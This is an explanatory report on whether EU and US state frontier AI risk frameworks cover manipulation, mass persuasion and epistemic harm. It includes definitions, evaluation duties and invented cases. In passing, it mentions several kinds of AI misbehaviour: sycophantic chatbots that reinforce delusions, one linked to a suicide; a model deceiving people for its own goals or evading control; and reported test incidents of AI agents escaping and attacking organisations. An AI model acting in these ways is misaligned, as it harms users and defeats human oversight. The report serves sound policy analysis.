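# Manipulation, mass persuasion and epistemic harm in frontier AI risk lists

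## What frontier AI risk lists are, and what counts as manipulation

Laws, voluntary codes and company policies for the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, list severe harms that developers must assess. They differ on whether to include manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "harmful manipulation", while most American frontier AI laws leave it out. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list that September.

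A frontier AI risk list is the set of severe harms that a law, code or company framework requires developers of frontier AI models to assess. Nearly all of these lists include biological weapons. Listing a harm matters because developers must then test for it, set limits in advance, put safeguards in place and report on it.

### What a listing sets in motion

The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, spells out these duties in detail. It applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have an incentive to sign because regulators presume that those following the code comply with the Act, which is binding.

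Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs state-of-the-art tests, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It also defines measurable levels of risk, which the code calls systemic risk tiers, based at least on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or recall the model until the risk falls. It must also give the EU's AI Office a written justification for judging the risk acceptable, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

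Developers must also search for other risks. If tiers do not suit a risk they find, they may use another criterion. The code allows no such exception for the four listed risks. Because manipulation is one of them, developers must state a measurable level of manipulative ability, however poor the available measures are. CSET notes that developers choose how much risk to tolerate. They cannot, however, change that limit as a release date approaches.

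Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the plainest example, biological weapons, a developer might set its threshold at the point where a model would let someone without laboratory training produce a dangerous pathogen. It can then run an uplift study, in which one group of novices attempts harmless stand-ins for the task with the model's help and another group has only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that the model gives someone. If both groups fail about equally often, the developer has the basis for a safety demonstration, meaning evidence and argument that the model's risk is acceptable. A safety case is the structured written form of such a demonstration.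 If the group with the model does far better, the argument has to rest on safeguards, for example by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests and that determined users cannot get round the refusals.

A threshold for manipulation first needs a definition of which persuasion counts as manipulation, because nearly everyone can persuade and much persuasion is welcome. It is fairly clear what to test for in the case of pathogens, because few people can make one.

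### Persuasion and its neighbours

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms that Google DeepMind's later work builds on. It uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions, fair or unfair, that the target could in theory resist. Some writers also use the word for force and threats, while others use it only for appeals to reason. The table applies the main terms to one situation, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation.

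| Form of influence | How it works | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence | Explains the survival rate, the side effects and the alternatives |
| Manipulation | Exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making | Plays on the patient's fears until she can no longer weigh the odds |
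| Deception | Instils a false belief; a special case of manipulation | Claims that no other treatment exists when one does |
| Coercion | Attaches a consequence that the person cannot realistically refuse | Threatens to withdraw all further care |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear and leaves all of them open | Mentions that 90% survive, not that 10% die |

Manipulation is usually hidden from the person it targets, unlike coercion, where the person knows why she gives in. It need not involve a lie, since playing on someone's emotions can influence them without giving them a false belief.

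Nudging is the contested case. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports no consensus on which nudges count as manipulation. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to give one figure first, so it can hardly be wrong to choose the more encouraging one. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded subway will inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes.

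Philosophers also disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. One family of views holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend an influential version of this view, defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. This view is appealing because people can't weigh an influence they don't notice. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure commonly count as manipulation too, even though they are hard to miss.

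Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that puts the target in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt, or attention fixed on something that barely matters to the choice. This account fits guilt trips well but not nagging, because a teenager who nags for a phone doesn't put the parent in a faulty state of mind. A third group points to pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging and emotional blackmail, though most of them claim only that some manipulation works this way. Shlomo Cohen abandons a strict definition and argues that cases shade gradually from the clearly manipulative to the clearly innocent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that anyone will capture the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is good enough for law if it identifies the forms worth regulating.

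Sunstein's standard seems the right one for a risk list. Nearly all these accounts describe manipulation as hostile to reason, so it can be roughly defined as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. This definition will still leave mixed cases. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming the client about his body.

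### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the loss of some control over one's own judgement, because the influence bypasses or overrides one's reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds, such as lost money or illness.

Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation can also cause process harm while leaving the person better off. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but begins to waver, until a friend uses a manipulative tactic to hold her to her decision. Although she benefits, it still seems plausible that the friend should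 have chosen an honest way if there was one.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, uses two AI models to explain Google DeepMind's concern. One gives a person facts that lead to a well-informed health decision, and the other uses fear to push the person into a harmful one. Because the example pairs a good process with a good outcome and a bad process with a bad outcome, it does not cover a model that frightens someone into a sensible choice or one whose accurate facts lead someone badly astray.

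Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that European rules define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The AI Act, for example, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues want developers to assess the process as well, partly because a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, when it has not yet affected users. They also hold that an attempt at manipulation can wrong a person even if it fails.

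Their measurements follow the same division. Propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy, how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, is a proxy for outcome harm. The researchers acknowledge that efficacy is an imperfect proxy because it counts every change of mind, including those produced by good arguments. Any harm they observe is also mild, since no ethics board would let experimenters inflict serious harm on volunteers.

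These terms describe what happens to one person at a time. Mass persuasion is aimed at large populations, through conversations or distributed content such as posts and adverts, and may be fair or unfair. El-Sayed and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems could change the nature of mass persuasion. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, a long conversation can persuade someone in steps too small to notice, and humans review only a small fraction of the exchanges.

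Epistemic harm is damage to people's or a society's ability to form well-founded beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. It only partly overlaps with manipulation, because a manipulative message doesn't damage the beliefs of a reader who sees through it immediately, and a society's knowledge can decline without anyone manipulating people.

### Four cases

A fraudster might use an AI system to write a message warning that the recipient's bank account will close in ten minutes unless she confirms her password. This is manipulation under every account of the term. The deadline is false, the sender hides who he is, fear keeps the victim from thinking carefully, and she loses money. The intent is also clear, because the fraudster means to deceive her and the model is his tool. The scam causes epistemic harm too, which may spread if people who have received many such messages stop believing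 genuine warnings from their bank. Whether such scams belong on a frontier AI risk list depends on their scale and severity. The EU's entry, for instance, concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

A political chatbot is harder to classify if it never states a falsehood but also never mentions a fact that hurts the party running it. Each message on its own looks like rational persuasion. But El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the features that make AI systems persuasive, grouping it with other ways of altering how a choice appears, and Noggle allows that even accurate information may manipulate through what the speaker selects. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, one-sidedness was part of the background. All participants received partial information, including the control group, who read cards that favoured one option, and the researchers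 looked for manipulative tactics on top of that.

Whether the bot is manipulative seems to depend largely on disclosure. If it carries the party's name, users know to discount what it tells them, as they do with a canvasser at the door. If it passes for a neutral assistant, its purpose is covert and its users falsely believe they have heard both sides, so it counts as manipulation on both the hidden-influence and the trickery accounts. It probably does little epistemic harm as one source among many, but it could do a lot as a population's main source of political information.

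The definitions differ most sharply over a flattering assistant that agrees with a user's delusion. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views regardless of the truth, can grow out of training on human approval, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The assistant can therefore entrench the delusion without anyone at the company wanting it to. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effects, which include reinforcing a belief, and do not mention intent, so the assistant's answers can qualify. Two years later Akbulut and colleagues, El-Sayed among them, describe manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. That wording excludes accidental flattery, although their method of counting manipulative tactics in transcripts does not require a finding about intent.

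In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle discusses the related case of an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever raises engagement. It may settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that such systems never manipulate, but Noggle expects many readers to dislike both answers. One could also grant that machines manipulate in some looser sense, or put the fault in carelessness, as Michael Klenk does when he defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether it reveals good reasons to the target. On a related view, the carelessness is the designer's. This last view suits a risk list best, since a regulator can inspect what a developer tested and fixed but not a model's intentions. The epistemic harm is not in dispute, and the outcome can be grave.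 El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

If millions of people ask the same assistant how a pension rule works and all get the same slightly wrong answer, this is not manipulation on most accounts, because nobody has targeted them, exploited a weakness or hidden a purpose. A very literal reading of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition might still cover it, because the definition leaves out intent, and a confident error misrepresents information and makes decisions worse. El-Sayed and colleagues presumably did not mean to include such cases.

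A mistake about pensions that many people get from the same model is still epistemic harm. It is harder to catch than mistakes from different sources, because comparing notes seems to confirm it instead of exposing it. Each person may lose perhaps a few euros, while the total is large. The European Commission's chapter counts a tendency to produce misinformation, and the number of people using a model, among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a developer might have to consider such an error in its open-ended search for further risks. The harmful manipulation entry would not cover it, because that entry concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and this mistake is not strategic.

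## The European Union lists harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation became a compulsory entry in the EU's code of practice through a chain of legal texts that starts with the AI Act.

### From the Act to the list

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk by three features. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to the final users.

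Under Article 55, developers of models that carry such risks must evaluate the models, partly by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article names no particular risk, but recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the Act and guides its interpretation, gives examples. They include harm to democratic processes and the use of models for disinformation, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

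The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter cite this recital as one basis for their list. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four "specified" risks, including harmful manipulation. For other risks, the developer compiles a list of candidates, considers their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic for its model. The candidates include risks to public mental health, freedom of expression and democratic processes, as well as radicalising or false content. A developer may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of one of these kinds. For manipulation, it can only conclude that the risk is small, and only after going through the scenarios, tests and estimates.

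This matters because it is doubtful that manipulation would pass the filter for every model. The chapter treats the link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and a smaller, older model may write a persuasive message nearly as well as the newest one. Other characteristics count towards a risk being systemic but aren't essential, such as whether it grows with a model's reach, is irreversible, or lets a few actors do disproportionate damage. Manipulation plausibly has all of these, since one operator can run thousands of conversations at once and a country can't easily repeat an election. The drafters settled the question in advance for all signatories by naming the risk.

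They did so over about nine months, with drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Slaughter and May (2025), a law firm, reported at the time of the March draft that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. The March draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk and no longer contained key performance indicators. The final text has ten commitments. Without such indicators, each developer chooses what to measure and where to set its limits, and has more freedom to do so for manipulation than for risks with established tests.

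The chairs who led the drafting attribute the final text to feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They give no separate reason for the wording on manipulation in their closing statement, but they say they had in mind some 5 to 15 providers and only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission adopts that reading, a developer would have to consider the persuasive power that its new model adds, and much less what any chatbot can already do.

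### The definition, clause by clause

The entry covers risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers and work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The entry's second sentence gives examples that every assessment has to cover, and the third describes possible consequences.

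The word "enabling" implies that someone uses the model as a tool. It covers a government that runs an influence campaign with the model and a firm that builds a persuasive product on it. It less clearly covers a model that misleads people to pursue a goal of its own, though the wording doesn't exclude this. Developers have to consider that case anyway, because deception also appears in the code's entry on loss of control.

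The chapter's glossary defines neither "strategic" nor "distortion". In ordinary use, strategic influence serves a goal, so the entry excludes honest errors and probably accidental sycophancy. But a company that knowingly tunes its product for engagement is arguably acting strategically. Either way, sycophancy can enter the assessment through the open-ended search, where public mental health is a candidate. The developer can still decide that the risk is not systemic.

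Because the entry counts plain persuasion among the means, the word "distortion" has to separate unfair influence from fair. A health ministry that uses a model to explain a vaccine truthfully to millions of people is persuading a large population, and it falls outside the entry only because it distorts nothing. A political party's truthful but one-sided chatbot is much harder to classify. One developer could treat it as ordinary campaigning and another as distortion, and the code contains no test that would show either to be wrong. A phrase about bypassing or weakening people's reasoning would have provided such a test.

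The words "or beliefs" widen the entry. For example, it covers a voter whom a chatbot has led to distrust an honest vote count, even if she never acts on that distrust.

The entry is also limited to manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A fraudster who uses a model to deceive one widow is outside it, but the same fraud run automatically against hundreds of thousands of people would seem to be inside. The code gives no figure for a large population. A single high-stakes decision-maker, such as a minister or military commander, could be enough. A central bank governor presumably qualifies and a school head presumably doesn't. It is less clear whether a developer should count a local official who certifies election results, or the staff who read a minister's briefings for her.

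The glossary defines only one of the three means, deception, as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition doesn't mention intent. Personalised targeting, which usually means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, can use entirely true content.

The second sentence of the entry adds models that significantly enhance these abilities. It singles out multi-turn conversations and influence that people are unaware of or "cannot reasonably detect". The entry therefore emphasises hidden influence but does not require it. In the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, and on that reading an openly partisan chatbot can still fall under the entry if it is persuasive enough. Accounts that define manipulation as covert, such as that of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, would not count such a chatbot as manipulative.

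The entry also doesn't give a baseline for "significantly enhancing". A model might add little to what a skilled human canvasser can do in any one conversation, but a great deal to what a small party can do with the number of canvassers it can afford.

The final sentence mentions harm only as a possibility. Such abilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including by exploiting people based on protected characteristics. The entry covers what a model would make possible, even if no one has been harmed, and this is its main difference from the Act's ban on manipulative practices.

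### The ban in Article 5

Article 5 has made certain AI practices unlawful since February 2025. Two of its prohibitions concern manipulation, and both depend on significant harm.

| | Article 5 of the AI Act | The code's entry on harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone who markets or uses the AI system | Signatories that develop models with systemic risk |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
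| Effect | Material distortion of behaviour | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs |
| Target | Any person or group | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Possible harm to democracy or fundamental rights |
| What follows | A prohibition | A duty to assess the risk and keep it acceptable |

The two rules cover different cases. If a companion app exploits a lonely man's dependence until he empties his savings account, Article 5 may well apply, because one victim and a serious loss are enough. The code's entry would apply only if the app did the same to a great many people. If a campaign of automated conversations moves 2% of voters towards rejecting a treaty, the code's entry seems meant for exactly that kind of case, but a prosecutor relying on Article 5 would struggle to show who suffered significant harm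 and from which conversation.

The penalties also differ. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine under Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum for model providers who breach their own obligations at €15 million or 3%.

### What a signatory has to do

Before testing its models, each signatory writes a safety framework that commits it to the criteria it will use to judge them, and gives the AI Office access to an unredacted copy. For every risk with tiers, which always includes manipulation, the company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on joint estimates.

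The developer then writes scenarios for the particular model. The code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail but provides no template. One scenario might describe a foreign government that runs thousands of conversational accounts before a referendum, and another an assistant that steers a minister's view of a trade dispute over several months. The choice of scenarios affects the rest of the assessment, because the developer has to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the misuser in the scenario could.

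The developer then gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with members of the public, including on effects on vulnerable groups. It combines this evidence with tests of the model itself, which must be at least state of the art, reproducible, and valid both within the test and as a guide to behaviour outside it. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, where one exists, and enough time to test it. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

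Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One lets a developer go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception could matter for manipulation because the field is young and has few specialists.

The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model on the market before July 2025 can be the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A new model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenarios and scores no higher, with small allowances, on quick tests of general and risk-specific ability. In effect, the code treats the manipulative abilities of older models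 as an acceptable baseline unless there is reason to think otherwise. The exception will mostly help smaller releases, since a new flagship model nearly always scores higher on general ability.

The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. This estimate can be qualitative. The code's examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", and a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact.

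A developer must use systemic risk tiers, not just a description in words, to decide whether the risk of harmful manipulation is acceptable. Measure 4.1 lets developers replace the tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four specified ones, and manipulation is one of the four. Its tiers must include a measure of capability, to which the developer may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics.

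A developer might conclude, after honest study, that its model's persuasiveness hardly matters and that nearly all the danger depends on how many people use the model and whether social media platforms detect campaigns. The code would allow it to add both factors to its tiers as further metrics, but not to define the tiers by them alone. The developer would still have to choose a level of ability, such as changing more minds in a controlled conversation than a professional campaigner does, and explain how stopping at that level keeps the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind has published a provisional threshold for manipulation. The code's approach depends on such a threshold being able to show that a model is safe, which is still an open question.

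The safety margin makes this harder. It has to allow for tests that underestimate what the model can do, later improvements to the model, and users getting round safeguards. Noisy measurements call for a wide margin, and a wide margin around a low tier could rule out models that are merely articulate. A developer can avoid this by setting the tier high, and the measure's only check on that is the duty to justify the choice.

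Signatories send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time of release. The report contains the justification for proceeding, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, all relevant test results (with human baselines where they apply), and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For manipulation, the samples may be the most useful part, because an official can read a conversation and judge whether the tactics are fair. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

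After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, and for its most capable models it updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed.

### Who signed, and what has happened since

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page it keeps up to date. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not bind them in practice. xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, the one on safety.

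A few months after dropping persuasion from its own list of risks, OpenAI signed a code that requires it to assess harmful manipulation and set risk tiers for it.

Meta declined to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The Act still binds Meta, and a company outside the code has to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). But the list of specified risks and Measure 4.1 don't apply to such a company, so it could argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk of its models, or judge the risk without tiers. The AI Office could disagree. On 3 August 2026, the Commission named harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms that the Act's duties address (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

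The signatories and the AI Office meet in a taskforce meant to make the application of the code coherent. At its meeting of 27 March 2026, scenarios for manipulation were still being developed with Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. The obligations had by then applied for almost eight months, so companies had been doing the required assessments without a shared picture of how the harm would come about. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered how usage data can inform risk assessment and "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk because competitors have released unsafe systems. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

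The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office will use its powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

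Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

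In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about test incidents in which their AI agents had broken out and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

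None of the reported questions is specifically about manipulation. The general questions about outside evaluation could cover it, since a company that hired nobody to test for manipulation would have to explain why. The incidents that currently alarm regulators concern hacking and control, and a small office is unlikely to spend its first months on the risk with the least settled tests.

### The case for listing, and two objections

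The best argument for the entry is that only the developer is in a position to look for manipulation. Before release, nobody else has the model, including the version without safeguards. After release, nobody else sees all the conversations on the developer's service. Each conversation is private and a slight push in one would seem insignificant, so neither users nor an electoral commission would notice a pattern across a million. Article 5 doesn't solve this, because it depends on significant harm that someone can trace. If developers don't look for manipulation, probably no one will know whether it happened.

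A compulsory entry also gives companies a reason to improve their tests for manipulation. Good tests are scarce partly because few companies have needed them, and if the entry were voluntary, a company could drop the subject whenever the tests proved awkward. The chapter's recitals cite the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment, as is the case for manipulation.

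Democracy groups object that the entry is too abstract. It refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers but leaves the details to the companies, including the choice of scenarios. A developer could formally meet the requirement with two implausible scenarios and a risk tier that no model will reach for years, without ever considering the next election in a country where its assistant is popular.

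Defenders of the code can reply that a more specific entry would soon be outdated. A list drawn up in 2025 around fake articles and cloned voices would have barely covered assistants that talk to the same person every day. Companies are also supposed to supply the missing detail in their scenarios, and the AI Office can reject thin ones. This defence depends on how well the office scrutinises them, and the chairs themselves asked the Commission to expand its safety unit to 100 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and calling on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Outside groups can't do this checking instead, because full model reports don't have to be public. On balance, the abstract wording seems defensible, and the secrecy around how companies apply it seems the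 bigger problem.

Industry objects that the risk is too speculative. It argues that nobody has used a chatbot to destroy a democracy, that propaganda worked before AI, and that a duty to limit persuasive ability could make models worse at tutoring, health advice or arguing a point. The code partly addresses this by letting a developer who thinks the risk is low estimate it as unlikely and give its reasons, and by requiring effort in proportion to the risk. The recitals also favour targeted safeguards that preserve beneficial abilities. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the risk when almost nobody has been in a position to detect a smaller harm.

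The objection is much stronger against Measure 4.1. It is reasonable to require a company to investigate an uncertain risk, but harder to justify requiring it to express that risk as a measurable level of ability when the same chapter accepts a plain "moderate" as an estimate of how bad the harm could be. A developer that finds the available measures uninformative can't say so and propose something better than a tier, although it could for public mental health. The drafters could have kept manipulation on the compulsory list and still allowed other acceptance criteria for it. Nearly all the arguments for listing manipulation would still have applied, and companies would have had one less reason to treat the exercise as a formality.

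## Most American frontier AI laws leave manipulation out

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI models, and none of these laws lists manipulation among the harms that developers must assess. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so for now these states set the binding American rules.

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that brought it close to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The New York and Illinois laws take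 effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws matter well beyond the three states. Lawmakers estimate that the states make up about 40% of the American AI market, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports, and a developer is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for Illinois and Texas. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework to match the three laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

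### One definition in three statutes

All three laws call the covered harm "catastrophic risk". In SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

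- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

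New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. New York adds that a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as lost property. (WTOP News gives the Illinois damage figure as $1 million, but the statute has $1 billion.)

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code's entry on harmful manipulation |
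|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 | No figure |
| Lost or damaged property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, without lost equity value | More than $1 billion | No figure |
| Single incident | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Pathways | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
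| Target | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Exclusions | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | None |

Two of the listed crimes involve unfair influence. Extortion is a form of coercion, and the theft clause includes "theft by false pretense", which is deceiving people for money. The laws therefore cover some unfair influence, but only when it causes deaths, injuries or property losses on an enormous scale.

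The state laws also cover fewer models than EU law does. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The gap probably matters most for manipulation, because smaller models may be nearly as good at it as larger ones.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a group with foreign money sets AI agents to work before a close election. The agents pose as neighbours, hold four million private conversations and move enough votes to change the winner. Nobody dies or loses property, so the campaign doesn't meet the threshold for casualties or damage in any of the three states. A lawyer might argue that the new government's policies cost businesses more than $1 billion, but few courts would accept that the model materially contributed to losses that came through an election, a legislature and a budget. The campaign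 also follows none of the pathways, because the definition includes no election offences and misleading a voter isn't theft. If the group's staff supervised the agents, the condition about human oversight isn't met either. Under the EU code, however, a covert campaign aimed at a whole electorate is a very clear example of harmful manipulation.

Suppose a fraudster sets a model to phone pensioners while posing as their bank, then leaves it to run unsupervised. Over six weeks it takes $1.2 billion from 200,000 people. This is theft by false pretence, and the amount exceeds the threshold. Each statute defines property to include intangible property, so money in a bank account presumably counts. The state laws can therefore cover this case, but two conditions could still exclude it.

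One is that the model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A fraudster who reads the results every evening and adjusts the script might take the scheme outside the clause, even though the victims would lose just as much. The other is that the harm must come from a single incident, a term none of the statutes defines. The scheme could count as one incident or 200,000. California's criminal courts add up thefts committed under one plan when they decide how serious a theft is, which suggests treating the scheme as one incident. No court has yet applied that reasoning to SB 53.

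The EU entry has neither condition, so it would probably cover the fraud even if a person supervised the calls.

In the third case, a popular chatbot tends to agree with users who tell it that their families would be better off without them. Over eighteen months it contributes to 80 suicides. The number of deaths is high enough, but they happen in different homes and months, so they hardly arise from a single incident. SB 53's pathways exclude the case as well. California treats encouraging a suicide as a felony separate from murder, and SB 53 doesn't list it. The chatbot hasn't evaded anyone's control either, since it behaves as its training shaped it to.

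The EU entry probably excludes these deaths too, but a signatory would still have to consider them in its open-ended search for further risks, a step the American laws don't require.

New York's law originally came closer to covering manipulation. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm" and required 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the present figure. But the harm didn't have to come from a single incident, and the clause on autonomous conduct covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York treats intentionally helping someone to commit suicide as manslaughter, so a chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides could arguably have fallen under the Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's term and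 required the harm to come from a single incident.

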